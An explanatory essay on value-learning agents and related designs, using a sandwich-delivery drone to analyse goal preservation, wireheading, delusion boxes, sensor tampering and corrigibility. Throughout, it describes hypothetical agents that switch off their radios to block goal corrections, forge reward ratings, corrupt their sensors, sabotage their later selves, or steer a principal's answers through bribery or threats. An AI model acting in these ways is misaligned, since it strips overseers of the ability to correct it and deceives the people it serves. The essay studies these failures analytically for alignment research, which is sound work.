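# Value-learning agents: AI designs whose goal is a utility function they have yet to learn

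## What is a value-learning agent, and what problem was it meant to solve?

A value-learning agent is a theoretical AI system whose goal is a utility function, a scale of better and worse outcomes, that it does not know at the start. Its designers specify what counts as evidence about the right utility function, and the agent pursues whatever the evidence so far favors. *Learning What to Value* (Dewey, 2011) describes two designs. The observation-utility maximizer scores possible futures with its current utility function, not by the reward it expects to receive. The value learner averages over many candidate utility functions, weighting each by how probable the evidence makes it.

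Value-learning agents were meant to avoid the problems with two existing ways of giving a capable agent a goal. Designers could write the goal down beforehand, but the agent would inherit every mistake in it and have a reason to resist correction. Or they could reward good behavior, but the agent might find an easier way to get the rewards than behaving well.

### The parts of the model

The forum essay *Value learners & wireheading* describes a drone that has to bring a sandwich to a customer who may be at home or at work. The drone is the agent. Anything it can do at a given step, such as turning left or texting the customer, is an action. Anything it receives, such as a camera image or a reply, is an observation. The full sequence of actions and observations is the history, written h. The customer, whose wishes the drone is meant to serve, is the principal.

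A utility function, U, gives each possible history or world a number, higher meaning better. A crude one for the drone might assign 1 if the sandwich reaches the customer's home on time, 0.9 if it gets there late and 0 if it never does. The drone cannot be sure what will follow from an action, so it weights the utility of each possible history by its probability and adds up the results. The total is the expected utility of the action a:

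$$EU(a) = \sum_{h} P(h \mid a)\, U(h)$$

Suppose the short route over the harbor gives the drone an 80% chance of arriving on time and a 20% chance of ending in the water, while the inland route gives it a 95% chance of arriving, but late. The harbor route scores 0.80. The inland route scores 0.95 × 0.9, or 0.855, so the drone flies inland. When theorists write that such an agent "wants" something or "has a reason" to do it, they mean only that doing it raises this score.

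The usual defense of modeling a machine as an expected-utility maximizer is a theorem from economics, which the AI researcher Omohundro (2009) presents in *AGI-08 Talk*. An agent that does not behave as if it maximized some expected utility is open to exploitation. For example, if it prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis, it will burn fuel going round in circles. Omohundro expects a system that can improve itself to remove such weaknesses, but this describes a limit, and real systems may stop well short of it. The forum essay fairly calls value learners "computationally unrealistic". The model is useful for working out what a design gives an agent reason to do, but much less useful as a plan for a program.

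### A goal written in advance

The drone's utility function above contains a mistake. It rewards delivery to the customer's home, but today the customer is at work. The drone will leave lunch on an empty porch and still receive a perfect score. *Reward Learning* (Van Roy, 2025) makes the same point with King Midas, who asked that everything he touched turn to gold and then found that this included his food and his daughter.

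Making a system more intelligent does not fix a badly specified goal. Soares (2015), in *The Value Learning Problem*, imagines a superintelligent system told to cure cancer without harming the patient. Those instructions don't rule out stealing resources or kidnapping people for experiments. A clever enough system would understand that its designers wanted neither, but it could understand their intentions without adopting them. Similarly, people know that natural selection "intended" sex for reproduction, yet most of them do not conclude that contraception is abhorrent. Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, also point out a technical obstacle, which is that the agent itself has to evaluate the utility function using its own internal picture of the world. If that picture is inside a neural network that the designers cannot read, they may have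 no way to write "the customer has lunch" in terms the agent can use.

A wrong goal would matter less if the operators could simply replace it. Omohundro (2008), in *The basic AI drives*, argued that sufficiently advanced systems will tend to protect their utility functions from modification, a tendency called goal preservation. In the drone example, an operator notices the porch problem and starts to upload a new function that rewards delivery to the office. The drone evaluates the upload with its current function. If the upload succeeds, the drone will fly to the office and no sandwich will reach the house, which the current function scores at 0. If the drone switches off its radio for ten minutes, it can still expect a score close to 0.855, so it switches off the radio. Nobody programmed the drone to protect itself; the behavior follows from comparing the two expected scores. In a later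 post, *Rational agents have universal drives*, Omohundro (2013) gives the example of a robot built to win chess games, which would resist a change that made it play checkers as well, because it would then play less chess.

The tendency has exceptions. Omohundro's talk lists a utility function that refers to its own stored contents, a function so large that the agent gains by deleting parts it expects never to use, and a conflict in which the agent deters an enemy by visibly adopting a desire for revenge. The 2013 post adds that a system facing destruction may accept a modified goal that keeps part of the old one. Only this last exception is much use to an operator who has found an error, and it requires threatening the system.

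Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) formalized the argument in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* and found when it holds. They concluded that the ability to self-modify is harmless if and only if the agent foresees how a modification would change its later behavior and judges that behavior by its current utility function. The harm they had in mind was an agent replacing its goal with one that is trivially easy to achieve. But the same conditions are an obstacle for an operator who wants to install a corrected goal.

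Some philosophers reject the general claim. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, argue that an agent that drops its goal never fails to pursue a goal it has, because it does what the goal requires until the change, and afterward the goal is no longer its own. In an online discussion of the paper, a critic replied with the case of Marian, who needs two days to paint a wall blue and will lose that goal unless she presses a button on the first day. If she decides not to press it, she is choosing to defeat a goal she still has. The disagreement is over whether to judge the future by the agent's present goal or its later one. One of the paper's authors granted in the same discussion that an AI might preserve its goals for reasons other than instrumental rationality alone, for instance because its preferences already rank futures by its present values.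 The expected-utility maximizers of this theory are built that way, so the older argument holds for them. It is less certain whether the argument extends to every rational agent.

### A goal supplied by reward

In reinforcement learning, nobody has to write the goal down. A person or a program watches the agent and sends it a number, the reward, and the agent acts to collect as much reward as it can. In the terms above, this is the special case in which the utility of a history is just the most recent reward. The drone's customer might rate each delivery from 0 to 1 in an app. If the customer starts working at the office, deliveries to the house earn poor ratings and the drone changes its route without anyone editing its code. Everitt and Hutter observe that running such an agent only requires giving reward in proportion to one's satisfaction.

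The drone's goal is now the rating, so if it discovers that it can write ratings into the app's database itself, doing that serves its goal better than any delivery. This is called wireheading, which means gaining reward by taking control of the reward signal instead of doing the task that the signal stands for. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) traces the word to experiments that Olds and Milner published in 1954, in which rats with electrodes in the brain's pleasure centers stimulated themselves compulsively and neglected food. A machine can wirehead without feeling pleasure. Omohundro describes a chess robot with an internal register that counts its wins. If the robot's utility function is higher when the register is larger, adding to the register directly is easier than playing chess.

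Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, studied the problem using an idealized agent with unlimited computing power and a "delusion box". The box sits between the world and the agent's senses and can replace any observation with one the agent chooses. Their reward-seeking agent sets the box to report the maximum reward forever, and it will try this even when it is unsure the box exists. If it can get half the maximum reward on average without the box, it turns to the box by the time it considers the box two-thirds likely to exist. A higher average reward without the box raises that threshold but does not remove it.

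A wireheading machine is not necessarily harmless. A drone that has forged a perfect rating, for example, still has a reason to stop anyone from fixing the database. Ring and Orseau compare wireheading to drug use, but their agent, unlike an addict in a stupor, can still reason and take in information about the world. They also let the environment overwrite the agent's code, which gave the agent something to lose. In the simple case they worked through, the best policy for gaining reward was then the same as that of an agent whose only task is to survive.

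Omohundro's remedy was to define utility by what should happen in the world rather than by a register. Everitt and Hutter agree that this removes the motive to wirehead. They compare the reward-seeker to someone who would plug into Robert Nozick's experience machine, a device that offers a lifetime of pleasant delusions, and the agent with a utility function over the world to someone who would refuse. But somebody still has to write that utility function correctly in advance.

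### Evidence in place of a prize

Value learning is meant to keep the flexibility of reward without making the reward signal the goal. Suppose the drone has two candidate utility functions, one valuing a sandwich delivered to the house and the other a sandwich delivered to the office, and starts with equal confidence in each. A text that reads "I'm at work today" or a poor rating for a delivery to the house shifts its confidence toward the office. The designers specify how probable each candidate is after a given history, and this specification, called the evidence rule, replaces the finished utility function. Ratings and messages still guide the drone, but neither candidate assigns any value to a rating. Both value a delivered sandwich, which a forged database entry does not provide.

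Everitt and Hutter compared the approaches on whether the agent is easy to control and whether it avoids wireheading. Reward-seekers are easy to control but don't avoid wireheading, while agents with a fixed utility function avoid wireheading but are not easy to control. For value learning, they entered "depends" on both points, and the designer has to supply the evidence rule.

### What "open to revised values" can mean

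The description of a value learner as open to revised values can mean at least three things, not all of which the design provides.

The drone may be learning more about a fixed target. The customer wants lunch delivered to a particular place today, and the drone starts out unsure where that is. Each message narrows the possibilities, which changes the drone's estimate but not the target.

Accepting outside correction is a different ability. Suppose the programmers wrote the evidence rule so that the drone reads "the usual place" as the house, but the customer has always meant the office. The drone may apply this rule flawlessly to every message and grow more confident in the wrong answer. The programmers then need the drone to let them change the rule or switch the drone off. *Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2025) calls a goal corrigible if it gives the agent no incentive to avoid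 updates that arrive through designated channels.

Another problem is how to follow a principal whose values change. If the customer gives up meat in March, the ham sandwich that was right in February is wrong in April. An agent that has correctly learned the February preferences won't necessarily aim to satisfy the April ones, and it could even have a reason to talk the customer out of the change.

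Hudson lists three reasons for changing an AI agent's goal: the designers specified it wrongly, the agent failed to learn a goal they had specified properly, or the designers now want a different goal. In the first two cases the agent needs to be corrected, and in the third it needs to follow the change. Value learning was built to narrow down the possible goals, which is a different task from all three, so an agent's success at it does not by itself show that the agent will accept these changes.

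Even the narrowing-down raises a difficulty. Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, argues that learning values differs from learning facts because the agent already has values while it learns. Without any, it would have no motive to do anything, including learn. A drone gains nothing from a false belief about the wind over the harbor, because it still ends up in the water. A belief about its goal may lack that check. Suppose the house is two streets away and the office is across the harbor. If a text reading "home" makes the house the right destination by the drone's own standard, the text also makes a high score easy to reach. The drone can predict the customer's likely answer, and it can choose whether to ask, when, and in what words. Armstrong's examples of steering the answer range from asking when the respondent is tired to bribery, threats and taking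 over the communication channel.

The central question about value-learning agents is therefore whether they have a reason to control the evidence about their goal, as reward-maximizing agents have a reason to control their reward signal.

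## Does an observation-utility maximizer leave its own goal and sensors alone?

An agent has a motive to control the evidence about its goal only if the goal depends on evidence. The simpler design in *Learning What to Value*, an observation-utility maximizer, lacks this motive because it starts with a complete utility function and keeps it. Dewey argued that such an agent has no reason to rewrite the function, falsify its memories or corrupt its sensors. His arguments about the function and the memories mostly hold, but the one about the sensors works only if the designers have already written a utility function that distinguishes good sensor data from bad.

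### Two rules that differ in one term

At step k the agent has a history so far, h<sub>&lt;k</sub>, and has to choose an action. Dewey's reward maximizer uses the rule

$$a_k = \arg\max_{a} \sum_{h} (r_k + \dots + r_m)\, P(h \mid h_{<k}, a)$$

and the observation-utility maximizer uses

$$a_k = \arg\max_{a} \sum_{h} U(h)\, P(h \mid h_{<k}, a)$$

Both are weighted sums like the one for expected utility, taken over every complete history h that could follow, up to a final step m. P is the probability the agent assigns to h if it takes action a now, and it covers the agent's own later actions as well as its observations. "Arg max" picks the action with the highest total.

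The two rules differ only in how they score a history. The reward maximizer adds up the rewards from r<sub>k</sub> to r<sub>m</sub>, which it will receive from outside as part of its observations. The observation-utility maximizer applies U, which is part of its own decision procedure, to the whole history. The second rule builds on work by Nick Hay, whose *Optimal Agents* (2007) Dewey cites.

Suppose the sandwich drone can forge a perfect customer rating with a 99% chance of success and then stay at the depot. Under the reward rule, forging scores 0.99, more than an honest flight is likely to earn. Under the utility rule, it scores 0 because no sandwich reaches the house.

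### Rewriting the goal and falsifying memories

Dewey first argues from goal preservation that the agent won't change its own utility function. If the drone replaced U with a function that gives every history a 1, it would have no reason to leave the depot. Its current U gives that future a 0, so the drone leaves its code alone.

Everitt and colleagues found that self-modification is harmless if an agent scores the future with its current utility function and foresees how editing itself would change its later actions. Their example of a chess-playing agent shows why both conditions are needed. The agent finds a bug in its text interface that lets it set its own utility to 1 forever by typing a command instead of a move. If it scores each future moment with the utility function it will have at that moment, its best policy is to type the command. If it uses its current function but assumes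 that editing itself won't change its later moves, it is indifferent to self-modification and might damage itself by accident. Only an agent that meets both conditions reliably keeps playing chess.

Dewey's rule uses the current utility function, so the argument holds as long as P accurately predicts what the edited agent would do. Everitt and colleagues assumed that the agent knows the effects of its edits. A real agent would have to learn them, possibly by making a bad edit.

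*An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020) describes another exception, in which an agent living among others gains by changing its goal because they then treat it better. This works only if the others can at least partly observe its utility function and the agent is not so powerful that their treatment of it hardly matters. For example, if residents along the short route let through only drones that visibly care about their gardens, the drone might adopt that goal to deliver more sandwiches. A utility function can also assign value directly to being changed. Neither case contradicts Dewey's rule, since in both the change scores well under the current function.

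A similar argument applies to memories. Suppose the drone could plant a false memory of having already made today's delivery. Its later self would believe the job was done and go home, leaving no sandwich at the house. The drone's present calculation includes this outcome, so the false memory would make its later decisions worse by its present standard. The exception is a utility function that scores the memory itself, such as one that scores the win register of Omohundro's chess robot.

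### Corrupting the sensors

Observations are different, because they are part of what U evaluates. Suppose the drone tapes a photograph of a delivered sandwich over its camera, so that its history contains a long run of images of a sandwich on the porch. If U gives a 1 to any history with such images in it, the drone's current, unaltered function gives this history a 1.

Dewey answers that U must account for the reliability of the sensors. If the drone covers its camera, U should treat the resulting images as worthless, however good they look. The drone then gains nothing by tampering. But the designers have to provide such a function, because the decision rule doesn't guarantee one. Everitt and colleagues likewise note that their result covers an agent changing its utility function, but not an agent changing the observations that the function takes as input.

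Ring and Orseau's delusion box models that possibility. The box at first passes every observation on unchanged, but each of the agent's actions has one part that acts on the world and another that gives the box a new program. The agent does not know this in advance, but Ring and Orseau assume it has explored enough to think that such a box probably exists. They compared four agents that differ in what gives them utility and how they weight the future.

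| Agent | What gives it utility | Does it keep using the box? |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement-learning | The reward contained in each observation | Yes, to set the reward to its maximum |
| Goal-seeking | Observations that meet a fixed goal, the sooner the better | Yes, if faking them is quicker than achieving the goal |
| Prediction-seeking | Correct predictions of its next observation | Yes, to feed itself an easily predicted sequence |
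| Knowledge-seeking | Ruling out possible environments | No, because its own forgeries teach it little |

Ring and Orseau call these results "statements" supported by "arguments", which is a weaker standard than theorem and proof. Their argument for the knowledge-seeker covers only an ideal version that already knows its true environment, though Ring and Orseau expect the learning version to behave similarly. Even if immune, the knowledge-seeker would be of limited use to the customer, because an agent whose only goal is to learn about its surroundings has no particular reason to bring the customer lunch.

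The goal-seeker matters most here because it is an observation-utility maximizer. Its utility function is fixed, and it uses the present one to judge the future. The utility of reaching the goal halves with every step of delay. If the shortest convincing forgery takes n observations and the honest route takes l actions, the agent uses the box at the latest when its probability that the box exists passes

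$$P(\text{box}) > 2^{\,n-l}$$

If two forged camera frames would meet the goal and an honest delivery takes ten steps, the threshold is 2<sup>−8</sup>, so the drone would need to see only about a 0.4% chance that it can forge its camera feed. If the honest route is as short as the forgery, the threshold rises to 1 and this argument gives no reason to cheat.

Unlike the reward-seeker, the goal-seeker also has to blind itself, because it must replace the images that tell it about the world. If the environment can also damage its code, Ring and Orseau expect the goal-seeker either to find a safe place before using the box or to pursue the real goal. Preventing bad self-modification would not be enough to stop agents from using the box. They point out that even a Gödel machine, a proposed program that rewrites itself only after proving the rewrite useful, would use it.

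The utility function of Ring and Orseau's goal-seeker reads only observations, while Dewey's utility functions read the whole history, which also contains actions, including those that reprogram the box. U could therefore give no credit for images that arrive after such an action. Everitt and colleagues consider this the main advantage of utility functions over rewards. However, the designers would have to identify which actions corrupt the observations. Taping a photograph over the lens is an obvious case, but they would also have to recognize a sequence of motor commands that happens to park the drone in front of a poster of the house. Everitt and Hutter say that predicting which limb movements will subvert an agent's senses is typically very hard to get right.

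### Utility computed on a model of the world

Hibbard (2012), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, proposed a way to avoid listing the forbidden actions. The agent first infers a model of its environment from its interactions. It then computes utility from what the model implies about the world, and the observations matter only as evidence. If λ is the inferred model and z is a possible course of events in the world, the idea can be expressed as

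$$U(h) = \sum_{z} P(z \mid h, \lambda)\, u(z)$$

where u scores the events themselves.

Suppose the drone has learned from earlier flights that a covered lens shows whatever is covering it. It considers taping the photograph over its lens and staying at the depot. It predicts that this would produce excellent images, but under its model they carry no information about the porch. The probability that a sandwich is there might be 1%, so the plan scores about 0.01. The drone's general knowledge of how cameras work is enough to produce this low score without a rule against photographs.

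Hibbard supported the proposal with two examples of agents that avoid self-delusion under this kind of utility function. In a later note, *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* (2013), he writes that he does not become a methamphetamine addict because his model of the world predicts what addiction would do to his health and his marriage, and he cares about those now. The preprint *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) also proves that the agent will not rewrite its utility function, which rules out an indirect route to self-delusion. The proof assumes the agent modifies itself only for a strict gain. Everitt and colleagues later dropped this assumption and showed that even an agent that breaks ties arbitrarily makes only harmless modifications.

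Hibbard acknowledges that the designers cannot refer directly to anything in the agent's model when they write u, because the agent has yet to learn that model. Instead, they have to supply descriptions, of a sandwich or a customer for instance, that the agent will match to structures in whatever model it learns. Those descriptions are assumptions about the world. Hibbard accepts that the method will not work in arbitrary environments but expects it to work for agents that people build to act in the physical world.

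The model also has to be accurate. Hibbard answers that an agent with a bad model will have simpler problems than wireheading, such as picking up a pistol to dry its hair. This is a good answer for an agent that is wrong about nearly everything, but a weaker one for a drone that has an excellent model of wind, traffic and batteries and a small error about when to trust its camera. Such a drone would be competent enough to find and exploit the error.

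### Utility functions that endorse delusion

Everitt and Hutter turned the case for utility over world states into a short proof, which also shows where it can fail. They divide the state of the world into two parts. The inner state, š, includes where the sandwich is, and the delusion, d, is whatever the agent has done to its own sensors. If the utility function depends only on the inner state, the value of an action a is

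$$V(a) = \sum_{\check{s}} P(\check{s} \mid a)\, u(\check{s})$$

The delusion has dropped out of the formula, so the agent gains nothing by choosing one.

Defining utility over world states doesn't guarantee that condition, however, because the agent's sensors are part of the world too. Everitt and Hutter give the example of a function whose value is the reward signal after it has passed through the delusion. This is a legitimate function of the world state, and it reaches its maximum when the agent fixes its sensors to report 1. An agent with this function deludes itself even though it has an accurate model and judges the future by its current goal, because a deluded state best satisfies that goal. Hibbard told them that his model-based functions differ in spirit from their inner-state ones, though they think a similar argument covers both.

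The condition does not have to hold exactly. If tampering with the sensors can change the utility of a given inner state by at most 0.01, the drone will never give up more than 0.01 of real delivery value to tamper with them. Everitt and Hutter tentatively suggest approximating the condition by scoring every small patch of the agent's internal representation in the same way and adding up the scores, so that the sensors contribute only a little to the total. This requires the representation to be laid out roughly like the world and the principal to care about equally about all parts of it. That might suit a goal such as happiness across a whole population, but it suits the drone badly because its customer cares a great deal about one porch.

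### Whether any agent fits the form

A more basic objection comes from an earlier draft of Dewey's paper, which Tyler (2011) brought to an online discussion group that April. An appendix argued that very intelligent reward maximizers behave badly. Dewey remarked that it would be convenient to prove a characteristic behavior for observation-utility maximizers too, but impossible, because any agent can be written as one.

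For any agent A, we can define a utility function that gives a history 1 if every action in it is the one A would have taken at that point, and 0 otherwise. An observation-utility maximizer with this function copies A exactly, since a single departure reduces its score to 0. Everitt and colleagues use nearly the same construction for agents that cannot modify themselves. The construction requires A's next action to be a definite function of the history. It therefore works for an ordinary computer program with a known random seed, but not for an agent whose choices are truly random, because picking the highest-scoring action need not reproduce that agent's probabilities.

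Some readers of the draft thought the construction was empty, because the machine has to work out what A would do before it can assign that action a utility of 1. The utility function therefore plays no part in choosing the action and doesn't help anyone predict it. This is a fair objection to using the construction to explain behavior, and the construction doesn't show that people or programs "really" have utility functions in any useful sense. But Dewey's point was only that the form rules nothing out, and a trivial example is enough to show that.

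So not all observation-utility maximizers leave their sensors alone. A drone that looks at a forged photograph all day maximizes some utility function, and so does one that rewrites its goal every week. A less artificial example is the function that adds up the rewards in a history. If U is that function, Dewey's second rule becomes the first.

In the thread that Tyler started, Curt Welch objected that Dewey was really describing reinforcement learning machines. He argued that any physical version of the agent needs one component to calculate expected utility and another to pick the action with the highest result, so the first looks like a source of reward that the second could seize. Dewey replied that a reward maximizer predicts what its rewarder will report tomorrow and tries to raise that number. The observation-utility maximizer uses its evaluating component today to compare futures,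 and a higher reading from that component tomorrow has no value to it unless U assigns value to such a reading. This answers Welch's objection to the design, but a builder would still have to make sure that the machine follows the design.

The objection doesn't refute the results about self-modification and delusion, because those results apply only to restricted kinds of utility function. Everitt and colleagues define utility over actions in the world and observations, with no record of self-modification, so their theorem doesn't cover the drone that values its Tuesday rewrite. Everitt and Hutter require a function that ignores the state of the sensors. Anyone who predicts that a particular system won't tamper with itself therefore needs evidence about which utility function it has, and showing that its behavior fits the general form doesn't provide that evidence.

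### The cost of a fixed goal

The designers therefore have to score every possible history at the start, including those in which the agent has altered its own camera, and each score has to reflect what happened in the world. Dewey's other design, the value learner, relaxes this requirement.

Mistakes in the utility function are also hard to undo. The calculation that stops the drone from setting its utility to 1 forever also leads it to reject edits that would correct its goal. Suppose the designers get everything in this section right but leave in the original error about the customer's address. The drone will not forge its camera feed or deceive its later self, but it will switch off its radio before anyone can redirect it to the office, deliver the sandwich to the empty house, and check that the sandwich is on the porch.

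## How does a value learner use evidence about its goal, and what in it stays fixed?

Dewey's second design keeps the decision rule of the observation-utility maximizer but replaces its single utility function with an average over many candidates, weighted by the evidence rule, P(U | h). The agent then chooses

$$a_k = \arg\max_{a} \sum_{h} P(h \mid h_{<k}, a) \sum_{U} U(h)\, P(U \mid h)$$

The equation contains two probability distributions. P(h | h<sub>&lt;k</sub>, a) is the same forecast as in the earlier rules, and the drone can test and improve it. If the drone expects still air over the harbor and meets a headwind, it learns that its forecast was wrong. P(U | h) is the designers' decision about what counts as evidence, and the drone cannot test it in the same way. If the designers decide that the words "the usual place" point to the house, no observation will show the drone that this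 rule is mistaken.

The inner sum applies to the complete history h, including messages that have not arrived yet. When the drone considers a future in which the customer texts "I'm at work today", it scores that future using the confidence in the office that the text would justify. Dewey claims that such an agent can learn and maximize any initially unknown utility function if the designers can tell it what counts as evidence about that function.

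### Why the drone asks

Suppose the house and the office are equally likely to be the right place. A delivery to the right place is worth 1 and a delivery to the wrong place 0. Texting the customer causes a delay that subtracts 0.1, and the customer's answer is always correct. The drone can score its plans with the weights it will hold at the end of each history, as Dewey's equation requires, or with the weights it holds now.

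| Plan | Scored with the weights after the history | Scored with the present weights |
|---|---|---|
| Guess a destination | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Ask, then follow the answer | 1 − 0.1 = 0.9 | 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4 |

If the drone uses the later weights, it asks, because whether the customer replies "home" or "office", it will then be certain of the right destination and fly there. With the present weights, it doesn't ask, because each destination still counts as half right whatever the reply, so sending the text appears only to lose 0.1. *Value learners & wireheading*, which introduced the drone, points out that this second calculation misses the benefit of asking, even though the drone would deliver the sandwich correctly afterward.

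When answers are reliable, the value learner asks only if asking lowers its score by less than the chance that its best guess is wrong. If it is already 95% sure which house is right, guessing scores 0.95 on average and asking still scores 0.9, so it flies straight there.

This behavior agrees with a theorem I. J. Good published in 1967. According to the summary in *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (London and Mohseni, 2025), free evidence cannot lower a rational agent's expected utility. One condition is that the agent's actions do not change the probabilities of the facts in question. The drone's text meets this condition if it only reveals where the customer wants lunch, but not if it could change the customer's plans.

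The theorem is about facts, and it applies here because the evidence rule makes the right utility function depend on a fact. Yudkowsky's *Moral uncertainty* gives the deliberately odd example of an agent that values eating cake at 8 if Lee Harvey Oswald shot John F. Kennedy and at 10 if Kennedy shot Oswald. That agent has a reason to study political history, because history determines how good cake is.

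### Later weights and the rewritten goal

Scoring the future with later weights sounds like the mistake that led the chess-playing agent of Everitt and colleagues to set its own utility to 1 forever. Heinisch, in *Universal agents and utility functions*, explored the same danger by imagining an agent whose goal appears on a screen that may show something different at each step. Heinisch compared three versions:

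- An agent that uses the function on the screen now, and plans as if it will never change, prepares for opportunities that its later self will predictably not take.
- An agent that scores each moment with the function on the screen at that moment will sometimes accept a "Simpleton Gambit", in which it receives maximum utility forever in exchange for always taking the same default action. It accepts if the immediate loss is smaller than the later gain.
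- An agent that scores everything with the last function on the screen always accepts.

Heinisch preferred the second version and invited readers to find its flaws. One reader proposed a fourth, which judges outcomes by its present function but correctly predicts what its later self will do. Another reader showed the benefit of that prediction with a two-move game. The agent sends A or B twice, and by its present function AA is worth 10, BB 1, BA 0 and AB −1. Before the second move, somebody will change its function so that AB is worth 10 and AA −1. An agent that ignores the coming change opens with A, and its later self follows with B, which is worth −1 by the original function. An agent that foresees the change opens with B and ends with BB, worth 1. Everitt and colleagues found this fourth kind of agent safe.

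Dewey's value learner most resembles the agent that uses the last function on the screen, but it lacks that agent's motive to rewrite the screen. The evidence rule determines its weights from the history, and the contents of a memory chip affect them only as the rule provides. If the drone overwrites its stored goal with "return 1" and stays at the depot, both candidates give a 0 to the resulting history, in which it tampered with its memory and delivered no sandwich. The forum essay describes the updates as an abstract process rather than a physical one. This protects the drone's goal from a direct rewrite, but the drone can still influence the messages that the rule counts as evidence.

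### The average is itself a fixed function

The inner sum in Dewey's equation depends only on h. Once the designers have chosen the candidates and the evidence rule, every complete history therefore has one definite score:

$$\bar{U}(h) = \sum_{U} U(h)\, P(U \mid h)$$

Putting Ū into the value learner's equation gives

$$a_k = \arg\max_{a} \sum_{h} \bar{U}(h)\, P(h \mid h_{<k}, a)$$

This is the rule for an observation-utility maximizer. A value learner is therefore an observation-utility maximizer with a more complex goal. For the drone, the whole of Ū fits in a small table:

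| Customer's answer | Delivery to the house | Delivery to the office |
|---|---|---|
| "Home" | 0.9 | −0.1 |
| "Work" | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| The drone did not ask | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The designers could have written these six numbers directly, without mentioning candidates or probabilities, and the drone would behave exactly the same way. The numbers don't change when a text arrives, and the drone uses the text only to determine which row it is in. Judging by later weights therefore avoids the chess agent's mistake, because the drone judges every future by Ū, which it already has.

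The reduction also works in the other direction, because any observation-utility maximizer is a value learner with a single candidate that always has probability 1. Both designs can produce the same behavior, so the advantage of value learning must lie in how much the designers have to write down. Six numbers are easy to list, but a working drone's history contains years of camera images. In *The Value Learning Problem*, Soares argues for an indirect method by comparing it to image recognition. Nobody can write a formal definition of a cat that works on video, but people can build a system that learns to recognize cats from labeled examples.

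An evidence rule is a compact way to fill in the table. Everitt and Hutter build theirs from a prior, which is a starting probability for each candidate in a class, and update it to a posterior as evidence comes in. For the drone, the designers might start with 50% on each destination. They might then assume that a customer who wants lunch at the house texts "the usual place" 90% of the time, and one who wants it at the office does so 20% of the time. After that text, the probability of the house is

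$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.9}{0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 0.2} \approx 0.82$$

The value learner's rule for using evidence is fixed, just as the observation-utility maximizer's goal was. The drone can move from 50% to 82%, but it cannot revise the 90% and 20% figures used to calculate that change. With a more elaborate rule, it could learn those two figures from the customer's past texts, but that rule would depend on further fixed assumptions.

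The designers also fix the scale of each candidate utility function, because averaging utilities requires a common scale. An agent with only one utility function makes the same choices whether that function gives a correct delivery 10 or 1, but the difference matters when the agent averages several functions. Suppose the drone is 80% sure that the house is the right destination, and the house function gives a correct delivery 1 while the office function gives it 10. Flying to the house scores 0.8 × 1, or 0.8, and flying to the office scores 0.2 × 10, or 2, so the drone flies to the office even though it thinks the office is probably wrong. Evidence about where the customer is can't determine the right scale. Soares cites toy models by Fallenstein and Stiennon of agents that are uncertain which utility function is true, and notes that the problems these models raise strongly resemble those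 of combining votes.

### Revisions the agent welcomes and revisions it resists

A value learner welcomes whatever its evidence rule treats as informative. The drone will pay up to 0.5 for a reliable answer when it has no idea where to go, and it gains nothing by ignoring a text that arrives for free. This is a real advantage over a simpler learner that judges plans by its present weights. Suppose such a learner is 60% sure of the house. If it flies there without reading its messages, it expects 0.6. If it reads them, there is a 40% chance that it will end up at the office, which its present weights value at only 0.4. Its expected score is then

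$$0.6 \times 0.6 + 0.4 \times 0.4 = 0.52$$

This drone has a reason to switch off its radio before the customer can tell it where to deliver lunch. Everitt and colleagues concluded that, in any design where learning changes the agent's initial utility function, an agent that protects its current goal will likewise want to turn itself into one that no longer learns. Soares describes a system trained to value human happiness that currently gives high ratings to cheap animatronic figures that imitate happiness. The system can predict that more training data would lower those ratings and lead it to build fewer figures, so it might remove its own learning mechanism if it can. Dewey's equation avoids this outcome because the value it assigns to a finished history already takes the later evidence into account.

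A value learner resists changes to the evidence rule itself. Suppose the drone has received "the usual place" and is 82% sure that this means the house, but the programmers know that this customer always means the office and start to upload a corrected rule. The drone scores the upload with its current rule. If the upload succeeds, the drone will fly to the office, which scores 0.18. If it blocks the upload, it will fly to the house, which scores 0.82. Blocking is therefore worth up to 0.64 to the drone, so it resists the correction as an agent with a fixed goal would.

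The same information could reach the drone as a text from the customer. If the text reads "I mean the office" and the evidence rule treats it as conclusive, the drone changes course without any conflict. The outcome depends on whether the rule already provides for the message. Designers could write a rule that also counts the programmers' statements as evidence, but the drone would then interpret those statements as the rule prescribes, which may not be how the programmers meant them.

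A value learner can also reach a point where it can learn nothing more about its goal. Yudkowsky describes an agent with two possible utility functions, where the right one depends on how a coin landed inside a sealed box that explosives then destroyed. The agent can never find out how the coin landed, so from then on it behaves as if it had one constant utility function, the weighted average of the two. The drone is in the same position if the customer's phone is dead and nobody else knows where the customer is. It is still formally uncertain, but it no longer has any reason to ask or wait.

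### Looking only a few steps ahead

Dewey's equation covers complete histories up to a final step m, which is too far for any real machine to calculate unless the task is short. An agent could instead look N steps ahead and evaluate whatever has happened by then, but the forum essay argues that this shortcut gives the agent a reason to sabotage its later selves.

Suppose the drone looks three steps ahead. At full speed it can deliver the sandwich on the third step, but its motor will burn out on the fourth. The drone doesn't consider the fourth step yet, so full speed looks best. One step later, it will foresee the burnout and slow down, making the delivery late. By its present standard that would be a mistake, so the drone gains by jamming the throttle open. It could also rewrite itself to look only two steps ahead at the next step and one step ahead at the step after that, so that it never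 foresees the burnout.

A commenter on the essay gives a human version. A hedonist who cares only about the next three years takes out a loan due after that and plans to spend it all on pleasure. But in two years the hedonist will care about the three years that follow, and will spend the time worrying about repayment. The original plan works better if the hedonist can prevent this worry.

An agent can limit what its later selves do without changing its own code. The essay's example is a Go program that looks a moderate number of moves ahead and then estimates how good the position is. If the program could predict that its later self would judge positions differently, it might make a weaker move now to remove options that the later self would misuse.

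Limited foresight also affects learning. If the customer usually takes five steps to answer a text, a drone that looks three steps ahead will count the drawbacks of asking but none of the benefit. It will guess, even though asking is the better choice under the full equation.

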